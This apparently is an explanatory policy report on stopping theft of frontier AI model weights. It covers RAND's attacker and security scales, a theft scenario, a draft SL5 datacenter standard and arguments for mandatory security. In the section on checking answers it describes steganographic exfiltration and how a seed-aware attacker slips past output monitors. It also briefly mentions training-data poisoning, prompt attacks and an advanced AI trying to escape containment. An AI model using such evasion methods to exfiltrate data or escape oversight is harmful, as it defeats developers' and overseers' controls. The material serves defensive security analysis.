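# How governments could stop the theft of advanced AI models: datacenter security, diplomacy, cyber disruption and partnerships with developers

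## What model weights are, who might steal them and how well they are guarded

A trained AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or model weights, stored in a file. The weights determine how the model turns an input into an output. During training, a program feeds the model text, images and other data and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. Anyone who has the finished file and enough computing power can run the model.

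That makes the file worth stealing. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, are mostly private firms, so their own security teams have to protect the weights from foreign intelligence services. A government that expects a theft has roughly four options. It can order the datacenter that holds the weights to cut off most outside access, put diplomatic pressure on the suspected attacker, disrupt the attacker's computer operations before they reach the target, or help the developer improve its security faster. The value of each option depends on what a thief would gain, how capable the thief is and how good the developer's defences already are.

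### What a thief would gain

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND (2024), focuses on the weights rather than an AI company's other assets because they combine all the expensive inputs to training. These inputs are computing power, training data and the researchers' own algorithmic improvements, and anyone who wants equivalent weights without stealing them has to assemble all of them again. RAND cites outside estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

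A thief needs much less: chips to run the model and a description of its architecture (the layout of the network before training), which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. RAND put the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or about 750 words. At that price, the money spent training GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. These estimates date from 2024 and prices differ for newer models, but running a model would still cost far less than training one even if the estimates were well off.

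The file is large by everyday standards but small for a datacenter. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits (one byte) each, takes up about 1 terabyte. RAND, again relying on outside estimates, places GPT-4 in the range of terabytes. The size helps the defender somewhat, because an engineer can memorise an architecture but not a trillion numbers, and a transfer that large is easier to notice than a stolen document. Still, over a connection of one gigabit per second, a terabyte takes only 8,000 seconds to transfer, a little over two hours.

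It also helps security that most people who work with a model never need to read its weights. A researcher or customer sends in a question and gets back an answer, so a company can keep the weights behind an interface that does not permit copying. But a commercial model has to be online nearly all the time, so the machines that hold its weights have to answer requests from the internet. This limits how far a company can isolate those machines while selling access.

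A developer cannot cancel stolen weights the way it can change a stolen password or revoke a stolen certificate, because the copy runs on the thief's own hardware, where the developer can't monitor it or enforce usage rules. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, a study of how the US federal government would cope with AI-related emergencies, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) point out that weights cannot be "unreleased". After a theft, they write, the government has few options and may need an agreement among all the actors who hold a copy. They conclude that the government should focus most of its preparation for this kind of emergency on prevention.

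Stolen weights lose value over time. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study of how to protect research know-how (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reports that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months across language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023. If that pace held, a rival could train a model of the same ability from scratch two years after a theft with about an eighth of the original computing power. The theft therefore gives the thief a head start of perhaps a few years, and delaying it helps the defender even if it can't be prevented forever. Weights can also reveal some of the techniques used to make them, a benefit to the thief that this estimate leaves out.

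### RAND's scales of attackers and defences

A security team that can keep out an amateur hacker may be unable to stop a foreign intelligence service, so a developer's security has to be judged against a particular class of attacker. RAND's researchers use two matching scales to do this. Operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) grades an attacking operation by its people, time, money and existing infrastructure. Security level (SL1 to SL5) grades a system by the strongest class of operation it can be expected to stop. The table pairs the two scales and gives a few of the measures RAND lists for each security level. Each level also includes the measures of the levels below it.

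| Level | Attacking operation (OC) | Defended system (SL) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs: one person with some professional skill, several days, up to $1,000 | Likely stops amateurs. Access controls, multifactor login, standard commercial security products |
| 2 | Opportunistic professionals: one capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Likely stops most opportunistic professionals. Weights only on servers, never on personal devices; outside security reviews |
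| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders: ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with real access | Likely stops syndicates or insiders. Few people with access, copy-resistant interfaces, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Standard operations of leading cyber powers: 100 people of varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | Likely stops most such operations. Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data built into hardware, four independent layers |
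| 5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states: 1,000 people with methods years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | Could plausibly claim to stop most such operations. Weights on a fully isolated network except for production use, eight independent layers |

RAND says that systems at the first four levels "likely" stop their class of attacker, but only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. The budgets also understate what a state brings to an operation, because an intelligence service has usually paid for its tools already and can reuse them on another target at little extra cost, whereas a criminal group may have to buy or develop tools for one job. OC4 operations are routine for the top cyber powers, which by RAND's definition can each carry out more than 100 a year. To indicate the scale of Chinese activity, RAND cites 2023 congressional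 testimony in which then FBI director Christopher Wray implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers. That is a rough official claim, and nobody has published a count.

RAND puts insiders at the third level, alongside organised crime, because a company has to spend about as much to stop one as the other, even though a disgruntled researcher has far more access and far less money than a criminal syndicate. A company at SL2 can therefore have good ordinary security and still have no real protection against its own staff, which RAND calls one of the biggest risks at that level.

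To decide which measures belong at which level, the researchers listed 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights. Fifteen are ordinary network intrusions, such as misusing someone's login or getting round access controls. Five work through people: bribery, extortion, a planted job candidate, pressure on the organisation as a whole, and access that the organisation has approved. Seven involve physical access to equipment or buildings, up to an armed break-in and a military takeover. Three go through suppliers, and three more through eavesdropping or through networks that the company believed it had isolated. The remaining five are specific to AI. One is distillation, in which an outsider trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one and so copies some of its abilities without obtaining the weights.

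Defending against one group of attack vectors does not protect against the others. A company might secure its network perfectly and still lose the weights through a supplier or a forgotten copy on a less protected machine. Eight of the 38 vectors are probably out of reach for attackers up to OC3 but feasible for states. RAND's researchers suspect that many companies have never considered these eight, since a firm that worries only about criminals has no reason to.

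All of this rests on expert judgement. The team interviewed 32 people from government, the security industry and the AI companies, and asked them to score each vector from 1 to 5 for how likely a single operation using it would be to succeed against an average technology company. The experts mostly agreed about the weaker attackers but disagreed widely about states. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system would seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The lower half of the scale is therefore fairly reliable, but the upper half, which matters most for government action, is a compromise between very different views.

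### How well developers are protected

RAND wrote in mid-2024 that SL5, the highest level in its security framework, was "currently not possible". Its researchers did not believe that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice would let a company defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, and they expected that a company aiming for SL5 would need help from the national security agencies. That judgement is now more than two years old, but in a later essay for IFP, a Washington think tank, the framework's creators proposed a national "sprint" towards SL5, which suggests that no developer had reached it by then.

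The best recent evidence on the lower levels comes from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who extended the RAND scale to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how behind a model. Each of their levels builds on the corresponding level for weights. They write that the lower-level measures match industry best practice that most frontier developers "might already be implementing". That claim is tentative because the team was defining benchmarks, not inspecting companies. Developers can probably begin the level 3 steps now, while levels 4 and 5 would change how a company works and might require government support.

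These assessments suggest that the leading developers probably meet most of SL2 and some of SL3 but fall short of SL4. This estimate draws on expert impressions, and individual companies may be well above or below it. If it is roughly right, a frontier developer today can expect to keep out most criminals who are not specifically targeting it, may or may not stop a dishonest employee, and cannot count on stopping even a routine operation by a leading intelligence service.

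Developers' own promises do not guarantee that model weights are well guarded. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. Such policies commit a company to stronger safeguards, including security, as its models become more dangerous. RAND found in 2024 that they often named the class of attacker a model should be safe from but did not yet contain concrete plans for the security measures. Companies can also change these commitments. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that month that the company had dropped its earlier pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate.

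In April 2026 a group of US senators sent identical letters to the heads of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and xAI, with nine questions to answer by May 20. Axios reported in *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) that the senators asked how each company vets and monitors staff with privileged access, how many Chinese nationals it employs, and how many of those can reach the weights, directly or indirectly. According to Senator Banks's office (2026), they also asked whether the companies can prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models, and whether they have a policy of telling the US government when they detect a threat. Anyone planning a government response would need those last two answers.

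### The record of theft

Few thefts or leaks of model weights are publicly known. RAND counted one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked and could not be recovered. It cited press reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. The press described both as leaks, and RAND does not attribute either to a foreign intelligence service. The International AI Safety Report 2026 found no publicly confirmed case of weight theft as of December 2025. Reuters also wrote that few cases are known, in an article about letters with questions that Representative Ro Khanna sent to five AI companies in September 2026.

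This is not very reassuring, at least where states are concerned. Most intrusions by advanced attackers last for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of top-level state operations they knew of had never become public. A careful thief would also copy the file and leave the original in place, so the developer would not notice anything missing. RAND also lists serious breaches at several US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft, even though all of them had invested heavily in security.

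Still, the lack of public reports is some evidence that large-scale theft of frontier weights has not happened. A state that widely used a stolen model would risk exposure whenever someone compared its outputs with the original's. States may also have felt less need to steal so far because they can download capable open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to use, and learn from other models by distillation. But a single theft could have happened without the public knowing.

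### A theft scenario and four ways to prevent it

Wasil and colleagues described one way such a theft might unfold. Their method is scenario analysis, which emergency planners use to test whether a government could cope with an event that has not yet happened. They do not claim that events will follow this path.

In their story, a US developer has built a model that forms long-term plans and runs experiments at superhuman speed. Early estimates suggest that it speeds up the company's AI research tenfold. The developer concludes that its safeguards are not ready and plans to pause further development for at least a few months. Meanwhile, US intelligence agencies pick up signs that foreign actors, including states, know about the model and may be planning a cyberattack to steal it. The company has spent heavily on security and limits access to a moderate number of researchers and executives,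 but its protections cannot stop a state. The study assumes this weakness and does not try to prove it. A foreign power then steals the weights, probably with an insider's help, and uses the model to build even more powerful ones. It either loses control of these models, because it lacks the safeguards the developer was waiting for, or keeps control and uses them to attack other countries.

The time between the warning and the theft is what matters for policy. Wasil and colleagues think intelligence agencies could detect that someone intends to steal a model, from intercepted communications or even from public sources. They name four things the government could do before the theft, and cover all four in three sentences.

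A government could require a security lockdown of the datacenter that holds the weights, sharply limiting who may enter or log in, which outside connections stay open and what software may run. This protects the weights directly and works even if the attacker is unknown, though it may do little to stop an insider who keeps his access.

A government could use diplomacy to try to convince the suspected attacker's government that a theft would do it more harm than good. For that, officials need a suspect, enough confidence to confront it and something to threaten or offer.

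The US government could "defend forward", a term from US military doctrine for disrupting hostile cyber activity at or near its source. American operators would target the attacker's systems before the attack reached the developer. This also depends on knowing who the attacker is, and it cannot stop a thief who carries the weights out of the building on a drive.

Finally, it could partner more closely with the leading developers to help them reach higher levels of security quickly. In the scenario, contact between the companies and the intelligence agencies has mostly been limited to workshops, roundtables and early talks about placing government security staff inside the companies. Some measures at the top of RAND's scale may take years to put in place, so a partnership that begins only when the warning arrives can deliver only some of them.

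## Locking down the datacenter

A government can order a lockdown in an emergency, or a developer can build the same limits on access, connections and software into its datacenters beforehand. The most detailed public design for a built-in lockdown comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 that works with security engineers from frontier developers, datacenter companies and government. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) is the group's first draft, version 0.1.

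The task force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to adopt SL5, the top level of RAND's scale, within six months of deciding to. Its draft therefore concentrates on things that have to be started years ahead, such as buildings and chips. The draft is written as additions to the catalogue of security controls kept by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and it relies on existing US government rules for most ordinary security.

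The draft is written for a developer whose models are close to doing AI research on their own. Thiergart and colleagues argue that at that stage, the developer earns more by using a model to speed up its own research than by having it answer customers' questions. Most of the rules below are much less burdensome if the model has no outside users.

### An isolated network and an inner zone for the weights

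The developer trains and runs its protected models on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to any outside system. A hacker on the internet therefore can't try a stolen password on a login page or probe a server for flaws. The network can still cover several sites, including city offices, if each site follows the same rules.

An air-gapped network still needs software updates and training data, and whatever carries them in can also carry malicious code. An air gap also doesn't protect against people who already work inside it, who at a frontier developer could include much of the research staff.

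For this reason the draft adds weight enclaves, which are smaller isolated zones inside the network. Only systems that need to read the weights directly run there, including those for training, inference (running the finished model), fine-tuning and research into the model's internal workings. Everyone else sends a request and gets back an answer. Each enclave sits in a single building, and no network cable directly connects two enclaves.

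Machines in an enclave run only programs that the company has tested, approved and cryptographically signed. Nobody may write and run code there interactively, as researchers normally do. An intruder who reaches an enclave, or a dishonest researcher, therefore can't just start a program that copies the file.

The weak point of signed code is the approval process. If an attacker gets a malicious change past the reviewers or steals the signing key, every machine in the enclave will treat the attacker's code as legitimate. To reduce this risk, the draft keeps software in an enclave to a minimum, so that reviewers have less to check.

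Code for AI research experiments follows looser rules. Thiergart and colleagues expect the protected models to write much of it, probably faster than people could review it, so they would let it run outside the enclaves on confined machines with few privileges. This keeps research moving, but it puts a large volume of unreviewed code just outside the enclaves that hold the weights.

### How long a bandwidth cap delays a theft

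An enclave still has to send out answers, and an attacker who controls it could send out the weights over the same connection. The draft's last line of defence is a hardware device on that connection that limits how much data can pass per second, even if every other protection fails and nobody notices the theft.

The minimum time needed to steal a model is the size of its file divided by the permitted rate. A one-terabyte model file contains 8 trillion bits. The table shows how long it takes to send at several rates, and how many tokens of ordinary output each rate would allow, assuming 4 bytes per token.

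| Outgoing rate | Time to send 1 terabyte | Tokens per second at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 312 million |
| 32 megabits per second | 2.9 days | 1 million |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 31,000 |
| 85 kilobits per second | 3 years | 2,700 |

A public service that sends a million tokens a second emits as much data as the whole model in about three days, so a cap that lets the service run cannot prevent the theft of the weights for long. A company using the model only for its own research can manage with far less. An output of 2,700 tokens (about 2,000 words) a second is enough for roughly 500 people to read continuously, though it might limit a large number of AI agents that exchange text with one another.

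The draft leaves each organisation to set its own cap based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects, and lists the exact thresholds as an open question. It also assumes that the model is much larger than the output that has to leave, and calls for other controls where it isn't.

A cap of 1 megabit per second would probably be too loose by itself. Ninety-three days is a short time for an intelligence service, since many advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years. For the cap to hold through three years of undetected theft, a developer would have to lower it to about 85 kilobits per second.

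Thieves can also compress the weights before sending them, which makes a cap based on the full file size too generous. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* studies this attack. If the model were still useful at a quarter of its size, the 93 days would fall to about 23. Copies in several enclaves cause a similar problem, because an attacker who controls two enclaves can take half the file from each. A sensible cap is based on the size of the smallest useful copy and the total outgoing capacity of all the sites that hold the model.

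The defender can use compression too. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that ordinary text generally compresses much better than weights do, so a company can tighten the cap without cutting off useful answers. The paper also sketches a setup in which the most capable model gives only very short answers to questions from a weaker "gateway" model, which writes the full text. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving bandwidth by deleting the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave, or by releasing only a plan for an experiment, which less capable models outside would carry out.

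A cap does little to protect small secrets. An encryption key or a few lines describing a new training method would pass through even the slowest connection in the table in well under a minute. The cap also doesn't apply to the encrypted physical drives that the draft allows for larger transfers. The security of those transfers depends on the encryption and on the people who handle the drives.

### Checking answers for hidden data

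A thief who fills a capped connection with weights pushes out the normal traffic, and staff will notice that the model's answers have stopped arriving. A careful thief would hide the weights inside the answers, a technique called steganography. If "big" and "large" fit a sentence equally well, an attacker who controls the server could choose "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1. The answer would look normal to anyone reading it, while an accomplice posing as a customer collected the bits.

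*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes a way to detect the theft of a model's weights. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a program then picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Anyone with the same model, prompt and seed should get nearly the same answer.

In their scheme, the company logs every prompt, answer and seed. A separate, trusted server takes a random sample of the logged answers and works out which token the model should have picked at each position. Checking an answer takes less computing time than generating it, because the server can process the finished text in one pass instead of producing it token by token. According to Rinberg and colleagues, this kind of processing typically has three to ten times the throughput of normal generation.

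The two servers won't agree on every token, because computers round numbers, and rounding in a different order can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. In the experiments, only about 2% of tokens were uncertain in this way. An attacker who wants to stay hidden can encode stolen data only in choices that rounding could explain, which leaves room for very little data.

The experiments used 500 prompts from a public collection of real chats and several open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. On the largest model, an attacker could get less than 0.5% as much hidden data past the check as they could send without it, so the theft would take more than 200 times as long. Stealing a one-terabyte model through a service with about a terabyte of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of about one. If the same factor held for the table's service that handles a million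 tokens a second, the time would rise from 2.9 days to about 19 months.

It is uncertain whether this would hold for a frontier model, because the models tested were far smaller and other hardware and software produce different amounts of rounding noise. Rinberg and colleagues also assume that the attacker has not taken over the checking server, cannot alter the logs, doesn't know which answers the server will check and cannot send data out another way, such as by hiding signals in the timing of responses. Their paper gives the false-alarm rate as under 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. Either rate would produce a large number of false alarms at a service that handles billions of tokens a day.

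In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, a follow-up that shares an author with the earlier study, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) ran the earlier classifier on four open-weight models. They raised an alarm at the first token in its most suspicious category. In one test, this rule flagged every stream of normal answers and none of the streams with stolen data. The result is partly due to their choice of rule, since Rinberg and colleagues had not specified how to combine suspicious tokens. A company could also use the check without alarms, by holding back any answer that fails and generating it again, but it would then have to check every answer rather than a sample.

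Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues replaced the single-token alarm with a running score. Each answer with more suspicious mismatches than normal traffic would produce raises the score, and each normal answer can lower it. The system triggers an alarm when the score passes a fixed threshold. The chance of ever triggering a false alarm is mathematically guaranteed to stay below 1%, however long the monitoring goes on, if the traffic stays similar to the normal traffic used for calibration. An attacker who didn't know the seed typically triggered the alarm within 6 to 14 answers, and normal traffic never did.

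An attacker who knew the seed did better by altering only near-ties. On one 30-billion-parameter model, this attacker hid about 0.03 bits per token and stayed undetected through 250 answers, the longest stretch tested. At that rate, a service sending a million tokens a second would take about eight years to leak a terabyte, but leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,400 tokens. Output checking can therefore greatly slow the theft of a whole model, perhaps enough to make public deployment defensible, but a developer can't rely on it to protect keys or short pieces of code.

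### Links, buildings and chips

Data that travels between sites passes through two encryption devices in a row, made by different companies, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. Cables that carry enclave traffic out of the secure area run through hardened pipes with alarms. These measures should stop someone who taps the line, but Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether any number of these encryption devices can secure a long link against a state. US government agencies and their contractors can use encryption devices that the National Security Agency (NSA) certifies to a higher standard, but other companies would need the government's cooperation to get them.

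The buildings follow Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), the US rules for rooms where people handle highly classified intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form a closed, soundproofed shell, with no windows unless safety codes require them. People enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, which stops anyone from slipping in behind a colleague. Motion sensors cover the inside, and guards must respond to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the facility stores its material.

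Computers give off faint radio signals and draw power in patterns that can reveal what they are processing, and a well-equipped intelligence service can record both from a distance. To counter this, the draft calls for shielded rooms, filtered power supplies and a ban on wireless equipment. Racks that hold protected weights also need enclosures that reduce signals to one ten-billionth of their power (a 100-decibel reduction) over a wide range of frequencies.

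None of these measures stops someone who is allowed to be in the room. Certification is another weak point, because the draft lets a company's own chief security officer approve a building, and that officer would find it hard to refuse when the company has a product deadline. Thiergart and colleagues say they aren't sure how much this approval would be worth compared with a government inspection.

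The most ambitious demands concern AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models. In an ordinary server, a host computer controls the accelerator and can read its memory, so an attacker who takes over the host can copy the weights. Under the draft, the weights arrive encrypted, only the accelerator can decrypt them, and it encrypts its results before the host can access them. Each chip proves its identity and software version before it receives any data, encrypts its traffic with neighbouring chips and runs only signed code. It should also detect attempts to open it, and may respond by erasing its secrets.

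Current chips don't do all of this. The draft calls for accelerators to control their own memory isolation, but on NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators it depends on a protected area in the host's main processor. Chip vendors also don't design against physical attacks. An attacker who controls the host might also leak the weights by combining approved operations that are harmless individually. Thiergart and colleagues mention two possible defenses. One is a research design in which the chip's built-in software checks the order of operations. The other restricts the chip to larger blocks of code that engineers have checked as a whole, which needs no help from the chipmaker but makes the software more complicated.

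A developer can't add these features to a chip it already owns. Chipmakers have to include them before they send the design to the factory, so a developer that wants them in 2029 has to negotiate years earlier. Chipmakers might be more willing to include them if more customers wanted them. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026) reports that ETSI, a European standards body, has published a specification for AI computing platforms that includes decryption tied to specific hardware and isolation between users of a shared accelerator.

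### Staff and suppliers

Someone has to maintain the enclaves, and that person could copy the weights for money or under threat. The draft sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels. Employees at the lowest level sign an ordinary confidentiality agreement and go through basic checks. Those at the third level report foreign contacts and face limits on second jobs, and those at the fourth notify the company of travel. The company intensively monitors the custodians of the weights, who are at the highest level, and restricts them even after they leave.

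All employees fill in a private version of the form that the US government uses for security clearances. For the top two levels, investigators also interview the employee and people who know them. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the bottom level and every 13 months at the top.

Besides screening staff, the draft requires two people to approve any sensitive operation on the weights, at least one of them a top-level custodian. Only custodians may enter the secure zone without an escort, and even they may not enter alone. A dishonest employee therefore needs an accomplice, who is hard to find and risky to approach.

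A private company still can't see everything a government can, because it may use only records it can lawfully obtain. A foreign intelligence service will also try to place or recruit people whose records look clean. Thiergart and colleagues call their system the strongest that seems feasible without the state, and say that developers may need government involvement to reach SL5. They also leave open how to screen foreign citizens to an equal standard, and whether privacy laws in California and Illinois permit the monitoring they want. These gaps are large because the industry has its main offices in California and employs many foreign researchers.

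A saboteur at a chip factory could also build in a backdoor that bypasses every protection described above, and the company would install the chip without knowing. Under the draft, developers should keep an inventory of suppliers, buy critical parts from more than one source where they can, and pass security requirements down to subcontractors. Before accepting a delivery of accelerators, a company tests a sample to check that the chips block access from the host and reject unsigned code. Inspectors can also examine parts with X-rays and electrical tests.

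Such checks should catch counterfeits and crude tampering. They are much less likely to catch a small change hidden among the billions of transistors on a modern chip, especially if only some chips in a batch contain it. Buying from several suppliers is also hard when few companies make leading accelerators. The draft acknowledges this and calls for other precautions when the market limits the choice.

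### What a company can do in days and what takes years

A government that learns of a planned theft may have only days or weeks to stop it, so the table sorts the measures by how fast a developer could put them in place. The time for the first group is estimated from what each step involves, because nobody has published a timed trial of an emergency lockdown at a frontier developer.

| Time | Measures |
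|---|---|
| Days | Cut remote access; reduce the list of authorised people; require two people to approve any operation on the weights; halt transfers between sites; block outgoing connections that are not on an approved list |
| Six months to a year | Gather stray copies of the weights on a few guarded systems; harden the interfaces; set up an insider-threat programme; complete the SL3 controls; switch on SL5 if the slow parts already exist |
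| Years | ICD 705 buildings; accelerators with the required protections; a fully vetted workforce; a tested supply chain |

Some steps are quick because they change permissions and rules on equipment the company already has. An administrator can disable remote logins in an afternoon. Finding out what will break is harder, since some of those logins belong to the engineers who keep the datacenter running. A company will move much faster if, before the government calls, it has listed who needs access in an emergency and rehearsed working without everyone else.

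Advice from US agencies would help with such a list. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes ten practices that NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued on October 16, 2026. They concern AI agents that break out of their assigned tasks, but several would work as well against a human thief. Operators should allow network access only to approved destinations, send that traffic through a monitored gateway and closely watch any channel through which someone could copy weights. Before restarting agents after an incident, they should confirm that the monitors, logs, lists and shutdown mechanisms work. This check is easy to forget, and a company that skips it in a hurry to lift a lockdown could leave itself more exposed than before.

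Emergency measures work best against routes of attack that haven't been used yet. If an intruder is already inside with a custodian's password, cutting remote access helps only if the intruder depends on it. An insider who stays on the shortened access list keeps his access, though he now needs a second person's approval. A company that doesn't know where all its copies of a model are can't protect them all within days.

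That last problem takes months to fix. RAND (2024) named seven priorities, among them fewer copies, fewer people with access and interfaces that resist copying. It said that none were widely in use and all were feasible within a year. RAND's much more detailed follow-up in August 2026, *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, lists 262 controls against organised criminals and insiders, which a company could introduce step by step over 6 to 12 months. The theft scenario of Wasil and colleagues probably involves an insider, so SL3 would make such a theft harder, although a state could still try methods that SL3 doesn't cover.

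The task force's six-month timeline for reaching SL5 applies only to a company that has already built the rooms, bought the right chips and vetted the staff. A developer that has done none of this can't reach SL5 in six months, however much it spends. Even one that has done it all would be only part of the way there if the warning came a few weeks before the attack.

A smaller facility might be ready sooner. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 sites that only run finished models. It says companies could build them now with proven technology, though it still calls for detailed designs and prototypes. The design separates the system into strictly divided parts and uses data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction. Engineers would prove mathematically that the most critical components behave as specified. This is a marked change from 2024, when RAND's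 view was that SL5 was not yet possible, but the new proposal is much narrower. Because the sites would have fixed software and few connections, RAND recommends them for national security and emergency response, not for general use. A developer might use one to keep running a dangerous model during a crisis, but couldn't train the next model there.

### What the design costs researchers

The first drawback is slower everyday research. A researcher who studies a model's internal workings normally tries an idea, looks at the result and changes a few lines of code, perhaps dozens of times a day. Inside an enclave, every change has to be tested and signed first. The draft doesn't estimate how much this slows research, and no developer has published a measurement. Teams that need only the model's answers will be affected much less, because they can work outside the enclave.

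One of the draft's lead authors had described some of these problems a year earlier in a conference talk, *Security* (Thiergart, 2025). She warned that the strict separation of information usual in US secret programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. She also thought it would be extremely hard to get the best engineers to move to remote datacenters in the desert. The draft deals with the second problem by letting offices in places such as San Francisco join the isolated network, but each office must meet the same building rules as the datacenter.

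The bandwidth cap conflicts with training across several sites. Developers may want to spread a large run over more than one datacenter, for example because a single site can't supply enough power. The sites must then keep exchanging updates to the model, and a full update can be about as large as the model itself. Sending a one-terabyte update each day requires a link of about 93 megabits per second, and a thief with access to that link could send out the whole model in a day. A cap restricts only the volume of data, so it can't block the theft without also blocking the training.

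Thiergart and colleagues accept that their rule may make training across several sites infeasible. They suggest a workaround they call speculative, in which the sites train separately and exchange updates once a day on encrypted drives. This might work for kinds of training that tolerate long gaps between updates. For other kinds, a developer would have to choose between one very large site and weaker protection. Thiergart and colleagues would be willing to reconsider the rule if someone could show that long-distance encrypted links are safe against a state.

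Incoming data is also a risk. Attackers can plant text on the web that instills a hidden harmful behavior in a model during training, or write a prompt or code that tricks a model into working for them. In an isolated network where AI models do much of the research, a successful attack could sabotage experiments or help leak the weights. Under the draft, all outside data therefore goes to a separate staging area, where automatic detectors examine it. People then review what the detectors flag, or at least a sample of it.

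The detectors aren't good enough for this job. Thiergart and colleagues write that reliable detection is still an open research problem and that the best available defences fail against sophisticated attackers. A developer would therefore bear the expense of the staging area, the delays and the loss of harmless data, and still not know whether a state had slipped something through. Bringing in less data would reduce the risk but leave its researchers working with old information. This looks like the least solved part of the draft, since money and time will eventually produce shielded rooms and better chips, but nobody knows whether a reliable detector is possible.

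### Whether any defence can stop a determined state

Some of the experts RAND interviewed doubted that any system could hold off a top intelligence service. RAND estimates that such an attacker has a better than 80% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that runs a model, compared with under 20% for an amateur. A state can also bribe an employee, corrupt a supplier or wait. One objection to security measures is therefore that if a state will eventually succeed anyway, they slow down developers' research for nothing.

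The usual reply is that imperfect security is still worth having. Thiergart argued in her talk that developers can make attacks a lot more expensive. She likewise argued that containment wouldn't hold a very advanced AI system forever if it tried to escape, but could allow time to find something better.

The value of a delay depends on its length. If computing needs keep halving every eight months, the computing power a rival needs to train an equivalent model from scratch falls by only about a quarter during a 93-day delay, so stealing the model is still worthwhile. After three years, the rival would need only about one twenty-third as much, and the stolen file would be worth little more than an old product. Rinberg and colleagues similarly note that leaks over days or weeks give security staff time to step in, while leaks over months or years may leave the thief with a model that is no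 longer valuable. A short delay is useful mainly if someone notices the theft and stops it.

Using several layers of defence can also lower an attacker's chance of success. Suppose a state has an 80% chance of getting past any one layer. Its chance of getting past four independent layers is about 41%, and its chance of getting past eight, the number RAND recommends for SL5, is about 17%. These figures are only an illustration, and real layers are rarely independent. A single custodian or flawed chip might let an attacker through several at once.

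Repeated attempts are the bigger difficulty. An attacker with a 17% chance who can try ten times without being caught has about an 84% chance of succeeding at least once. The layers therefore need alarms, so that an attacker who fails loses his tools, his recruit or his way in. The draft calls for developers to monitor the enclave's outgoing connection for unusual traffic and hidden messages, and to regularly test whether their own people can get data out.

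## Making security compulsory

Almost everything in the SL5 Task Force's draft is optional. A developer can adopt all of it, only the cheap parts, or none. A government that wants more certainty can make security a legal duty, but then it needs a standard to enforce, inspectors who understand AI datacenters, and a legal power that covers model weights.

### Why a company may spend too little

The main argument for compulsion is that a developer doesn't bear the whole loss from a theft. The developer loses part of its lead and perhaps some customers, while everyone else faces the cyberattacks or weapons that the thief might develop with the model's help. Suppose, for illustration, that a theft would cost the developer $1 billion and the rest of society $20 billion, and that a $100 million security measure would cut the chance of a theft by five percentage points. The measure would save the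 developer an expected $50 million, which is less than it costs, but it would save the developer and society together an expected $1.05 billion. The same gap appears whenever outsiders would suffer most of the harm.

Competition can widen the gap. Mitch, Malone and colleagues point out in the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (2025) that a developer may see security as a delay that its rivals are avoiding. A rule that binds all developers would remove some of that disadvantage. It would also replace the current mix of policies, under which companies test for different dangers and promise different protections.

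One argument against compulsion is that developers already have good reasons to protect their most valuable property, and the largest can afford excellent security teams. Strict rules also burden small firms most. Mitch and colleagues report that many businesses, particularly start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, find the US rules for handling classified information and defence data a serious barrier to government work. Strict rules might slow down even rich developers, which could help competitors in China that face no equivalent rules.

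The small-firm objection is weaker for AI than for most industries, because few companies train frontier models and a law can exempt the rest with a size threshold. The objection about speed is harder to answer, because isolating the weights does slow research. But weak security also helps a Chinese competitor if it lets that competitor steal the finished model.

Regulators of nuclear power can point to what a failure would do, but no security lapse at an AI company has yet caused a comparable disaster. With so little history to go on, support for a mandate depends largely on how dangerous someone expects the next few generations of models to be.

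### What other industries' rules had in common

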